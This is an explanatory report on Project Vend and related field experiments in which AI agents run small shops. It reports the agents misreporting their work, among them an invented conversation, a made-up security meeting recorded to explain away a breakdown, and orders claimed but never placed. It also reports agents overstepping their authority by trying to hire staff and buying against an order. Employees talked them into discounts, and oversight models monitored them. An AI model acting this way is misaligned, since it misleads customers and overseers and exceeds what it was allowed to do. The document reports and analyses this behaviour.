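# How AI developers and evaluation startups run and report field experiments with autonomous agents

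## What are these experiments, and how did the partnerships begin?

Since early 2025, a few AI companies have let an outside startup run a small business in their offices with an AI model in charge. The model chooses the stock, sets prices and answers customers. The best documented case is Project Vend, a shop that the startup Andon Labs operates in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

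Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are developers, companies that train and sell the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Andon Labs is an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests developers' models. The host is the organisation on whose premises the experiment takes place. In Project Vend, Anthropic is both developer and host. Its model is tested in its own offices, with its own employees as customers, so it matters who reports the results and on what terms.

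### Agents, simulations and field experiments

A language model takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as web search, email or a way to change prices. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again to get the next step. An agent is a model that repeats this loop for a long time, which means weeks or months if it is running a shop. The prompts, tools and memory around the model are called its scaffolding. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for weeks has to keep notes.

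Andon Labs first built a shopkeeping agent for a simulation called Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine. The company's founders described how it works that August in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee for the machine's location. It finds and emails suppliers, and other language models write the replies. A language model estimates how sharply demand for each product falls as its price rises. A simple linear formula then calculates sales from prices, with adjustments for weather, weekends and chance. In the first version, a run lasted 2,000 actions.

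Such a test is a benchmark because the conditions are the same each time, so anyone can use it to compare models. But a score can reflect a quirk of the simulator. xAI's Grok 4 earned far more than its rivals partly because runs were limited by the number of actions, not days. Grok 4 skipped ahead to the next day more often, so its best runs covered perhaps three times as many simulated days (Petersson's rough estimate), which gave the machine more time to make sales.

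A field experiment puts the agent among real people, goods and money. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, the founders of Andon Labs recalled that they built the first office shop with almost the same code as their simulation, and that replacing the simulated parts took about three days. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published on 27 June 2025, describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it for about a month. The experiment was still partly staged, because the agent's email tool could not send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

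The big change from the first Vending-Bench was that customers could message the agent. Anthropic's staff could write to Claudius on Slack, the office chat service. Backlund had expected the agent to study sales figures and adjust a range of snacks. Staff instead ordered odd items such as tungsten cubes and talked Claudius into discounts, and the shop lost money.

The founders disagreed in an interview about how closely an AI company's office resembles the outside world. Petersson thought the simulation was a better guide than the office to an ordinary vending machine whose customers don't know that an AI runs it, because AI researchers treat the agent as a mascot and a target. Backlund replied that people will try to trick any agent they can chat with. Later evidence favours Backlund, at least where customers know they are dealing with an AI. A clerk at the store Andon Labs has since opened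 in San Francisco said that what customers do most consistently is haggle with the agent, according to *What happens when AI runs a store*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Sources.

Another limit of field experiments is that nobody can run the same month in the same office twice. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson accepted that a store and a café are too few to show statistically which models make a profit, and saw their value in the behaviour they bring out. The evidence is therefore mostly a record of incidents. Readers can't compare these the way they compare benchmark scores, and they depend on whoever chose which incidents to report.

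### Andon Labs and its aims

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, Swedes who went to the same high school, founded Andon Labs in 2023 and joined the winter 2024 intake of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Y Combinator's company profile, *Andon Labs*, lists a team of ten. According to sources, they started out with the explicit goal of building "the safe autonomous organization". But in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, an undated blog post from the time when GPT-4 was the standard example of a current model, Petersson wrote that their first idea failed and that they had still not really settled on another. By then they had a customer, whom he does not name, to build things for, thanks largely to introductions from people in AI safety.

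Anthropic was certainly an early partner of Andon Labs. The startup's first work for it was dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something harmful, such as copying itself. Backlund told Latent Space that the company published none of this work. Vending-Bench grew out of the same concern. Safety researchers want to track whether a model can gather money over long periods without help, and a vending machine seemed about the simplest business on which to measure this.

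Andon Labs, a safety firm, says it wants organisations that run safely with no human in the loop, meaning nobody approves the agent's decisions. Its Y Combinator profile includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that models will keep improving, and that once agents work a thousand times faster than people, companies will stop making them wait for human approval, because waiting would lose most of the gain. He said almost nobody is preparing for this. Andon Labs therefore wants to run such organisations now, while they are small and mistakes do little damage, and to build controls for whatever goes wrong.

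The weak step in the founders' argument is the claim that speed will end human oversight. Laws, insurers or caution could keep a person involved even where that slows the work, and the founders say little about what might change the incentives they describe. In August 2025, Andon Labs was more cautious in practice than its slogan, since its staff still checked large purchases. A more modest case for the work doesn't depend on the prediction. Petersson described the shops as a staging area for new models, more informative than a closed simulation and less risky than release to everyone at once.

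Both founders also want the public to see that AI models are more than chatbots, and a shop people can walk into shows this better than a table of scores. The shop also advertises the company. San Francisco journalist Jay Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the San Francisco store had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool".

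### How the office shop came about

Latent Space asked Petersson how a tiny startup gets work from Anthropic. He said the founders built test tools they believed would be useful, put them on a server and let Anthropic use them for free. After a while, he said, Anthropic's people decided the tools were worth paying for.

Andon Labs made Vending-Bench next, independently, and hardly anyone noticed it at first. At one of their regular meetings with Anthropic about other tests, the founders mentioned the paper and said it would be cool to try a real vending machine. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the answer was "hell yeah". The founders wanted to put the machine in an office because they expected vandals to wreck it in a public place. Petersson also said that Andon Labs picks its projects largely by asking what would be fun, and that a real shop sounded fun and "maybe also scientifically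 useful".

Andon Labs proposed the experiment, and Anthropic supplied the model, the space and the customers. Anthropic does not say in its report whose idea the shop was. It credits Andon Labs with Vending-Bench and presents the shop as the logical next step. Andon Labs' founders are the only source for the origin story, and their memory is not perfect, since Petersson later recalled the first model as Sonnet 3.5 and Anthropic says it was 3.7. But in two interviews held months apart, the founders gave the same account of who proposed the experiment.

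Andon Labs got into Anthropic's office as an existing supplier, before it was famous. The dates also support this. Anthropic describes an episode at the shop that began on 31 March 2025, so the shop opened within two months of Vending-Bench's release. Backlund says the first viral post about the benchmark came around Easter, which fell on 20 April that year.

Petersson said an early selling point for developers was that a shop got their researchers to chat more with their own model and showed them how it behaved in situations unlike its training.

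### Where the agents have run

The known deployments up to late 2026 are these:

- Anthropic, San Francisco, from March 2025 at the latest. The shop was still running in spring 2026, by which time Anthropic's New York office had one too.
- xAI, summer 2025. Andon Labs installed a machine, the "Grokbox", about two weeks after the launch of Grok 4.
- Seven machines in all by August 2025, in the offices of "AI and AI-adjacent companies", according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The founders have also mentioned a machine at Y Combinator.
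- The newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, in a trial that became public in December 2025. Retail Customer Experience, a trade publication, describes it as a joint experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic. Reporters talked the agent into giving its goods away.
- OpenAI, by spring 2026. Sources mentions the machine but gives no starting date.
- Andon Market, a store in San Francisco on a three-year lease, from April 2026. An agent named Luna manages it and has human employees.
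- A café in Stockholm, from spring 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that its agent, Mona, received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations.
- Fortune magazine, for a short trial before a conference in June 2026. About 25 journalists sent requests to an agent named Vendo, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, recounts.

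Andon Labs is the evaluator, operator and host of both the store and the café. Since September 2026 it has also been inviting outsiders to run businesses on its platform, Pion. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and that Andon Labs hopes it will lead to far more real-world experiments than the company could run alone. If it does, many future field experiments will have no developer as host and may have no evaluator on site.

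It is less clear whether Google has a machine in its offices. The Latent Space host listed Google's AI lab, DeepMind, among the companies Andon Labs works with. *Andon Labs x BASIS*, a recruiting notice from Andon Labs and BASIS, says that Google uses Vending-Bench for major model releases. Both statements could be true if Google were a customer only for simulated tests. Petersson said that "most of the AI labs" now have a machine, but he didn't list them.

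Anthropic and Andon Labs have also moved beyond shops. *Project Pilot*, which lists both companies as authors, examines whether AI models can fly a drone on their own.

### What a partner can control

Four things shape what outsiders learn from an experiment of this kind, and different partners can hold each of them.

The first is the set-up, which covers which model runs, what instructions and tools it gets, and when a person steps in. An evaluator may write all the code and still not be free to design the set-up as it likes. Petersson complained that developers' internal bureaucracy made additions such as a camera impossible, and partly for that reason Andon Labs built a less restricted agent, Bengt, for its own office.

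The data include the chat logs, the accounts and the agent's notes. Only someone who holds the full record can check a published report against it, so other readers have to trust the report. Holding the data is less useful if nobody goes through them. Backlund said that Andon Labs skims the logs and sometimes has models read them, and that it is probably missing things.

Whoever controls the wording of a report decides which incidents to include and what to call them. When an agent tells a customer that an order is on its way but has ordered nothing, the writer can call it "hallucination", "forgetfulness" or "deception". Backlund wavered over this case in the 2025 interview and reached no firm answer. A developer with a model to sell and an evaluator with a safety mission might choose different words.

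The last is the date of publication, including the choice never to publish. A finding published while a model is new can affect who adopts it, but a year later it is mostly of historical interest. Andon Labs, for example, has published none of the results from its early dangerous-capability tests for Anthropic. The founders have not said whether they chose this or the contract required it.

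## Who did what in Anthropic's office shop?

Anthropic has reported on two phases of Project Vend. In both, the agent relied on people for almost everything it did in the physical world. They supplied the goods, filled the fridge and could refuse an order. The shop's profit or loss therefore depended on their work and prices as well as on the model.

### Phase one: one agent and a fridge

In the first phase, a single agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for a month. According to its prompt, the agent owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also described the "kind humans at Andon Labs", who would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic published an excerpt of the prompt with the fee and starting balance left blank.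 TIME magazine, which saw the research before publication, reports that the shop started with a net worth of $1,000.

A special order went roughly like this. A customer asked for a product on Slack. The agent searched the web for a seller and wrote to what it took to be a wholesaler. The message actually went to Andon Labs, whose staff must have bought the product somewhere and brought it to the office. The agent set a price, and the customer paid.

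The agent did some of this work well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities. It started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

It was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them told it that they were 99% of its customers.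 It announced that it would stop, but was offering discounts again within days. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that a colleague had got a discount code and the speaker hadn't.

The worst losses came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and the agent ordered about 40. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold most of them at a loss. In *What Is Claude?*, Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker reports that cube sales on a single day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. On a net worth near $1,000, that is about $170, most of the month's loss. The shop ended the month with a net worth of just under $800. Anthropic instead links the steepest fall to the purchase of the cubes. The two accounts may describe the same loss recorded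 at different times, but neither explains how the shop valued unsold stock.

A few decisions could explain a loss of $200. Accepting the Irn-Bru offer, for example, would have recovered about $85. So the month is better evidence of how the agent made decisions than of how much money such an agent tends to lose.

### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the family in the cartoon The Simpsons.

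The next morning the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. When it noticed that it was April Fool's Day, it recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. There it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the baffled staff and went back to running the shop. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the behaviour had lasted more than 36 hours and kept getting worse until the agent, in effect, reset itself.

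Andon Labs took part in the episode as well as observing it. Backlund said on the same podcast that the agent wrote to him in formal business language and he answered on Slack in very short messages. The agent complained that his replies were unprofessional and declared the business agreement over. Lewis-Kraus quotes Backlund trying to calm it down by explaining that it must have hallucinated a phone call to the company's main office, because there was no main office.

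Anthropic says it does not know what set off the confusion, but it concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was on Slack. Such false information might have contributed, and so might Backlund's curt replies. To find out, the companies would have to replay the conversation many times with different replies and truthful instructions, and neither has reported doing so.

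### Phase two: more agents, more tools, more cities

For the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the companies moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. They also rebuilt much of the scaffolding:

- A customer database let the agent track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries.
- The inventory system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item.
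- A web browser let it compare prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites, and payment links let it collect money before placing an order.
- A new procedure required it to research the price and delivery time of a product before quoting either.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as "CEO", setting targets and ruling on financial requests.
- A third, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and hats.
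- The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Backlund told Latent Space about a further change that is missing from Anthropic's post. A single agent had been switching between unrelated orders in perhaps ten open Slack threads. Andon Labs split it into parallel branches, each with the context for its own thread. The branches shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be talking with one agent.

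Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude models for dangerous abilities, and Andon Labs came up with the CEO, Seymour Cash, to stop losses from discounts, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Logan Graham, who leads the Red Team, describes in the article how a colleague tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised a discount. In one message, Seymour Cash demanded approval of all financial decisions and banned any price under a 50% margin, which means charging at least twice the cost. It also reported $2,649.20 in revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

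After Seymour Cash became CEO, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled, both gave up the full price of an item. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but granted about eight times as many. Petersson thinks this happened because both agents were helpful assistants underneath and drifted back to that behavior when they talked to each other for hours. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the CEO.

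Anthropic gives these changes as counts, without the number of sales. The shop was adding machines, so some of the extra refunds may have come from having more customers. For the same reason, discounts per sale may have fallen by more than 80%.

As the second phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared across all locations combined, but Anthropic conceded in passing that the business could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. When CBS News visited, there were already machines in three cities, and Graham said that Claudius "has lost quite a bit of money". His remark is consistent with the weekly figures if the early losses were larger than the later gains, or if he was thinking of the early months.

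Employees also talked the agents out of some of their plans. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to fix a price for a large January delivery of onions until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to act as security officer. It backed off when another employee told it that it had no authority to hire. Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

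### Who approved the purchases

According to the companies, a person had to carry out or approve the agent's spending in both phases. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' database, so the agent had no money it could send to a shop. In phase one, the agent sent its orders to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. In phase two, the agent could browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic writes that it did not give the agent a payment interface, so that the agent would always check with a human before buying.

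Backlund said in August 2025 that Andon Labs was always involved in big purchases but was "very lenient" and tried not to get in the way. He said it would step in if, for example, someone had "severely jailbroken" the agent, meaning tricked it into ignoring its instructions, and it ordered a $6,000 titanium cube. In its report that month on all seven of its machines, Andon Labs says a human at the final purchasing step stopped a sale of MacBooks at $5 each. Its staff also handled refunds by hand, and human review stopped at least one unsuitable email to an outside organisation.

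These checks limited how badly the shop could do. If a person blocks a ruinous order, the accounts don't include the loss it would have caused, though they do include the loss on forty underpriced cubes. The published results therefore describe an agent whose worst ideas someone could veto, and neither company says how often that happened. The agents later gained more freedom, and by spring 2026 they could buy from Amazon by operating the website themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius had once completed a checkout before reading the CEO's order not to make the purchase.

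### The division of labour

Anthropic and Andon Labs both say "we" when they describe the shop, so it is hard to tell which company did some of the jobs. Petersson said "we" prompted the CEO to put profit first, and Anthropic's posts also use "we" when discussing the prompts in general. Anthropic credits Andon Labs with the shop's hardware and software, but VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025) reports that the two companies developed the tools together. The first version reused most of the Vending-Bench code, so Andon Labs probably wrote the first prompt too.

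In the table, "documented" means one of the companies or a news outlet has identified who did the job. "Inferred" means the evidence suggests who did it but isn't conclusive.

| Task | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model | Inferred: Anthropic, perhaps with Andon Labs | Inferred: both; Anthropic describes the upgrade as a joint change |
| Wrote the prompts | Inferred: Andon Labs, with changes by Anthropic possible | Inferred: both |
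| Built the tools | Documented: Andon Labs; VendingMarketWatch adds Anthropic | Documented: Andon Labs. Unknown: Anthropic's share |
| Stocked the shelves | Documented: Andon Labs | Documented: Andon Labs, and two named people in other offices. Inferred: the two work for Anthropic |
| Approved purchases | Inferred: Andon Labs, which received the orders | Documented: a human. Inferred: someone at Andon Labs |
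| Bought the goods | Inferred: Andon Labs. Unknown: whose money it used | Inferred: Andon Labs. Unknown: whose money it used |
| Watched the logs | Documented: both, according to VendingMarketWatch | Documented: Andon Labs. Unknown: how much Anthropic read |
| Wrote the report | Documented: Anthropic published it. Unknown: Andon Labs' part in the drafting | Documented: Anthropic published it. Unknown: Andon Labs' part in the drafting |

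The least certain details concern money. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a diagram of phase two with arrows running from the agents to wholesalers and, separately, to Andon Labs as logistics partner. This suggests that outside suppliers had replaced the pretend one by then, but it doesn't establish who paid them or whether the agent's books recorded the full price.

Andon Labs has said the most about the monitoring. In August 2025 its staff could still read almost every customer conversation. Other language models, which it calls oversight agents, checked short, overlapping stretches of messages as they came in and flagged obvious misbehaviour. These stretches contained too little of the history to show whether an agent was telling the truth, so the company also occasionally ran the exported logs through a reasoning model. Andon Labs also gave the agents a place for notes,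 told them nobody else could see it, and read the notes.

Petersson said that, as part of the monitoring, Andon Labs had begun to experiment with having a second, trusted model edit an agent's replies before anyone sees them, and with blocking some replies to see what the agent does. He didn't say which office this involved. If this happened at Anthropic, two models produced some of the replies that customers read.

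### What follows from the overlaps

Anthropic made the model, housed the shop, employed its customers and published the results. The customers talked the agent into discounts, but they also warned it about onion contracts and pointless employee discounts. They could make the shop look better or worse by how hard they pushed. Nothing suggests that anyone coordinated this, but the shop's income depended on colleagues of the people who would report the results.

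Anthropic's rules may have created some of the demand. Lewis-Kraus writes that the company bans nearly all branded merchandise, and the most popular custom product from Clothius, the merchandise agent, was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. If staff could hardly get branded items anywhere else, Clothius had a near-monopoly, and its profits are weaker evidence of its skill as a merchant.

Andon Labs, working as a contractor for Anthropic, built, supplied and monitored the shop and did its physical work. In phase one the agent bought its goods and labour from Andon Labs, so Andon Labs' charges affected the agent's profit. At a hypothetical rate of $20 an hour, ten hours of restocking would cost as much as the shop lost in the whole month. Anthropic doesn't disclose the real rate or say how Andon Labs set its wholesale prices.

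The same problem affects the improvement in phase two. Clothius sold some kinds of tungsten cube at a profit, which became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. An ordinary shop would have to earn back the cost of the machine. If Anthropic employees stocked the shelves in New York and London without charging the agent, that would also make the margins there look better. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent paid for the machine or the stocking.

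Andon Labs was both builder and monitor, which makes it harder to say why something failed. Anthropic attributes many of the early mistakes to missing scaffolding, which was mostly Andon Labs' work, but also suspects that its own training of Claude to be helpful made Claude too generous. Andon Labs stresses the training. As a contractor, it has a stake in both explanations, since one reflects on its software and the other on its customer's product. It has published at least one clear fault in its own software, which identified people on Slack by display name alone, so customers could impersonate an Andon Labs employee.

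There is a practical case for these overlaps. A shop with $1,000 in capital can't support an independent supplier, a paid shelf-stacker and an outside auditor, and a small team that does everything can fix a broken tool the same day. But the overlaps also meant that nobody outside the two companies could check the accounts or the explanations.

### Why the cause of the improvement is unclear

The shop did better in phase two, but we can't tell from Anthropic's evidence which change was responsible. Anthropic compared the same business at earlier and later times, and almost everything about it changed in between. Anthropic says that there was no clean break between the phases and that it kept adjusting the set-up throughout. Eight changes, each either present or absent, allow 256 set-ups, and Anthropic ran the shop with only a few of them, one after another.

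To measure the CEO's effect, for example, the companies would have needed to run two similar shops at the same time, one with a CEO and one without. Once there were several machines, they could have approximated this by introducing the CEO in New York a month before London. But Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations.

Chance is another difficulty. *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version of Andon Labs' simulated business benchmark, averages five runs for each model. Claude Opus 5 finished with about $11,200, give or take $2,100, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 with about $10,900, give or take $1,200. Five runs under identical conditions aren't enough to tell those two models apart, and Project Vend is a single run under conditions that kept changing.

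Some of the possible causes still have more evidence behind them than others. The evidence that the CEO helped is weak. Seymour Cash approved eight requests for each one it refused, a ratio that can be counted from its decisions without a control group. The timing also weakens the case for the CEO. At the end of August 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, although in one deployment a CEO had already been working with two other agents for months. Andon Labs doesn't name the host, but it may have been Anthropic, since the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and this CEO, like Seymour Cash, often talked about its "empire".

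Anthropic counts the new quoting procedure among its most effective changes. That is plausible, because an agent that looks up the cost before naming a price is less likely to sell at a loss, especially if it can always see what it paid. The procedure also raised prices and lengthened waits. In a message that Graham showed to CBS News, one employee asked why 120 grams of Swedish Fish sweets had cost $15. Well-paid staff in an office experiment may tolerate prices that would drive away customers elsewhere.

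The newer models probably helped too. Backlund said in spring 2026 that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it had less need for a CEO to check it. But Andon Labs had also kept improving the tools, and its staff's interventions were part of the treatment. In its August report, the company says its staff reminded agents of their profit goal when customers had led them astray, and that this helped.

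The customers also changed, though no one planned it. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, and fewer such requests would raise profits even if the agent had learned nothing. Anthropic lent the agent to The Wall Street Journal partly because the novelty was wearing off, and reporters who had not dealt with it before soon got free goods from it.

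Petersson made a stronger claim to Fortune in June 2026. As Lichtenberg reports, he said that after six months the shop was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He gave no figures. Six months after the opening would be around September 2025, only weeks after his company wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. The comparison with humans is also untested, since neither company has reported having a human run the same shop.

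## Who wrote the reports, and who chose their timing and wording?

Most of what the public knows about Project Vend comes from two posts on Anthropic's website, dated 27 June and 18 December 2025. Anthropic published both in its own voice and thanked Andon Labs at the end. Neither company has said who drafted the posts or whether Andon Labs could change their wording.

### Authorship and permission

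Neither post has a byline. Anthropic filed both under "Frontier Red Team" and "Policy". In the June acknowledgements, Anthropic thanked Andon Labs for its partnership. In December, it wrote that the project wouldn't exist without Andon Labs and thanked four people by name, two for looking after machines in their offices and two for sales advice. Daniel Freeman and Kevin Troy of Anthropic discussed the June research with TIME, but the magazine doesn't identify either as an author.

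Anthropic's staff appear to have written the reports, judging by the pronouns. The December post distinguishes "we" from "our partners at Andon Labs" and calls the customers "our Anthropic colleagues". But "we" also covers work that Andon Labs did or shared. Anthropic writes that "we" named the agent Claudius, while Andon Labs' founders also said "we" on The Cognitive Revolution when explaining that they wanted a mascot, looked for the human name closest to Claude, and added the surname Sonnet after the model. The two companies may have picked the name together.

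This may just be house style. On the Frontier Red Team's site, Anthropic also uses "we" when introducing cybersecurity tests it did in partnership with Pattern Labs, another outside firm. But joint authorship is possible, as with Project Pilot, the two companies' drone study.

Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published its own report on either phase. It has discussed the shop in interviews and covered it, without naming the host, in its August 2025 report on all its machines. On its Y Combinator profile, the company calls the machine at Anthropic's office "a huge hit", which is more flattering than anything Anthropic wrote in June.

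Neither company appears to have published a contract or any terms on who reviews drafts and who may publish. This is not evidence of what the terms are. When the podcast's host asked the founders in August 2025 how they balance disclosure against their relationships with developers, Petersson called the situation tricky and described no agreed rules.

That interview gives a little evidence of what happened in practice. The founders talked freely about episodes at Anthropic that Anthropic had not yet reported, so either no rule forbade it or they had permission. When the host asked how the machine at xAI compared, Backlund said they couldn't really say too much about the differences, and he didn't explain why.

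### When things happened and when they came out

The dates of the first phase come from Anthropic's published chart of the shop's net worth. According to the caption in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the chart runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The second phase has no clear start, and Anthropic dates few of its incidents. One can be roughly dated because a message from Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent, mentioned its target for the third quarter. If this was the calendar quarter, the message was sent between July and September.

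| Event | When it happened | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 13 March to 17 April 2025 | Anthropic, 27 June 2025 | 10 weeks from the end of the chart |
| Identity episode | 31 March to 1 April 2025 | Anthropic, 27 June 2025 | 12 weeks |
| Vote on a name for the CEO agent | By mid-August 2025 | Andon Labs' founders, 16 August; Anthropic, 18 December 2025 | Unknown for the founders; at least 4 months for Anthropic |
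| Seymour Cash's message about its target | July to September 2025 | Anthropic, 18 December 2025 | 11 to 24 weeks |
| Trial at The Wall Street Journal | Unknown | December 2025 | Unknown |

Ten weeks is not a long time to analyse an experiment and write it up. The vote is more interesting because Andon Labs reported it first. In August, Petersson described an employee who claimed to be passing on the votes of 164,000 Apple staff, which the agent counted, but he didn't say what the vote was about. Anthropic wrote about the election in December but chose a different incident. An employee named Mihir had suggested calling the CEO "Big Dawg", a colleague proposed "Big Mihir" instead, and Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. Staff had to take control back and give it to Seymour Cash. Andon Labs' founders didn't tell both stories as parts of one election until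 their Latent Space interview in 2026, most of a year after Petersson's account.

Anthropic effectively controlled the June publication date. It gave TIME an exclusive on the research before publishing on a Friday, so it must have set the schedule beforehand. It is unknown whether Andon Labs agreed to that date or could have published earlier.

### Did the reports follow product launches?

Anthropic published both reports after launching a new model. It released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, about five weeks before it reported on the shop run by Sonnet 3.7. The December post appeared less than three months after Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models in phase two, and less than a month after Opus 4.5, which Anthropic does not mention in the post.

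The June sequence can be read in two opposite ways. If Anthropic had wanted the shop to advertise a new model, it probably wouldn't have led with the old model's failures. But failures are easier to admit once a successor is on sale, and Anthropic could add that models were improving rapidly. The dates don't show which reading is right. Anthropic released major models in February, May, September and November 2025, so almost any day in the second half of the year came a few weeks or months after a launch.

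Anthropic also made another announcement on the day it published each post. On 27 June it launched its Economic Futures Program, which offers research grants of up to $50,000 and holds policy conferences on AI and work. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) was an exclusive for the news site Semafor, just as TIME had the exclusive on the shop. *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that on 18 December Anthropic opened up the specification for Skills, folders of instructions and scripts that teach Claude to do particular tasks. Skills fit the December post's point about set procedures, but the post doesn't mention them.

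The June match looks less accidental. Two outlets carried exclusive Anthropic stories on the same day, and both opened with chief executive Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Anthropic does not mention the shop in its announcement of the programme, or the programme in its post on the shop. But it describes the programme as an extension of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work, and it refers to that index twice in the June post. If Anthropic timed the report to anything, it was more likely a policy campaign on jobs than a product launch.

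Two dates are still weak evidence of deliberate timing. If, hypothetically, Anthropic announced something on half of all working days, two reports published on random working days would both coincide with announcements a quarter of the time. A search for announcements on a related theme will also find matches easily, because much of what an AI company does relates somehow to agents or work. An internal schedule would settle the question, but neither company has published one.

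### From a loss to a forecast

In the sentence below the June headline, Anthropic writes that it learned a lot from "how close it was to success" and from the curious ways the agent failed. It never defines success or says how close the agent came. The prompt told the agent to make a profit, and by that measure it wasn't close, because the shop lost about a fifth of its net worth in five weeks. The index on the Frontier Red Team's site has nearly the same sentence but doesn't mention the near-success or the failures. Someone may simply have shortened it, but the claim of near-success evidently wasn't needed to summarize the experiment.

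Further down, Anthropic writes that it "would not hire Claudius", which made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. In the next sentence, the company adds that most of the failures have clear paths to improvement, and after that nearly every criticism comes with a remedy.

Anthropic lists what the agent did well, "or at least not poorly", and what it did badly. The tungsten cubes appear in both lists. Anthropic counts it as adapting to customers that the agent took up an employee's joke request and turned it into a line of "specialty metal items". The agent also priced the cubes without any research, and this is listed as selling at a loss. Both descriptions are accurate, but a shop owner would probably record a single episode in which the agent took up a bad idea and lost money on it.

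Anthropic considers it "very likely" that many of the mistakes happened because the model needed more scaffolding. Its first example fits this explanation poorly. Anthropic says, with less confidence, that it has "speculated" that training Claude to be helpful made it too generous, which would be a fault in the model. The proposed remedy is still more scaffolding, in the form of stronger prompting and structured reflection on the business. The list therefore presents a weakness that may have come from Anthropic's training as something a better prompt could fix. Anthropic suggests changing the training itself only later in the report, when it proposes rewarding a model for sound business decisions.

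The forecast follows from this. Anthropic concedes that it "might seem counterintuitive" given the results, but thinks the experiment suggests "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon". The argument has three steps:

1. Better scaffolding could fix many of the failures.
2. Models in general are getting more intelligent and better at handling long histories.
3. An AI doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it. In some cases it only has to match human performance at a lower cost.

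Little of the argument for this forecast comes from the shop experiment. The experiment identified the failures, but Anthropic had not yet reported whether better scaffolding would fix them. The second step relies on progress across the industry and the third on ordinary economics, so a reader who accepted both could have made the same forecast without any experiment.

Earlier in the post, Anthropic had also said that if the agent couldn't run such a simple business, this would suggest that "vibe management" was not yet about to follow "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write software with little checking. The agent did fail, but Anthropic could still call AI managers plausible without contradicting itself, because "not yet" and "on the horizon" are compatible. That makes the forecast very hard to test, since success would have supported it but failure only postponed it.

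### Is the favourable reading fair?

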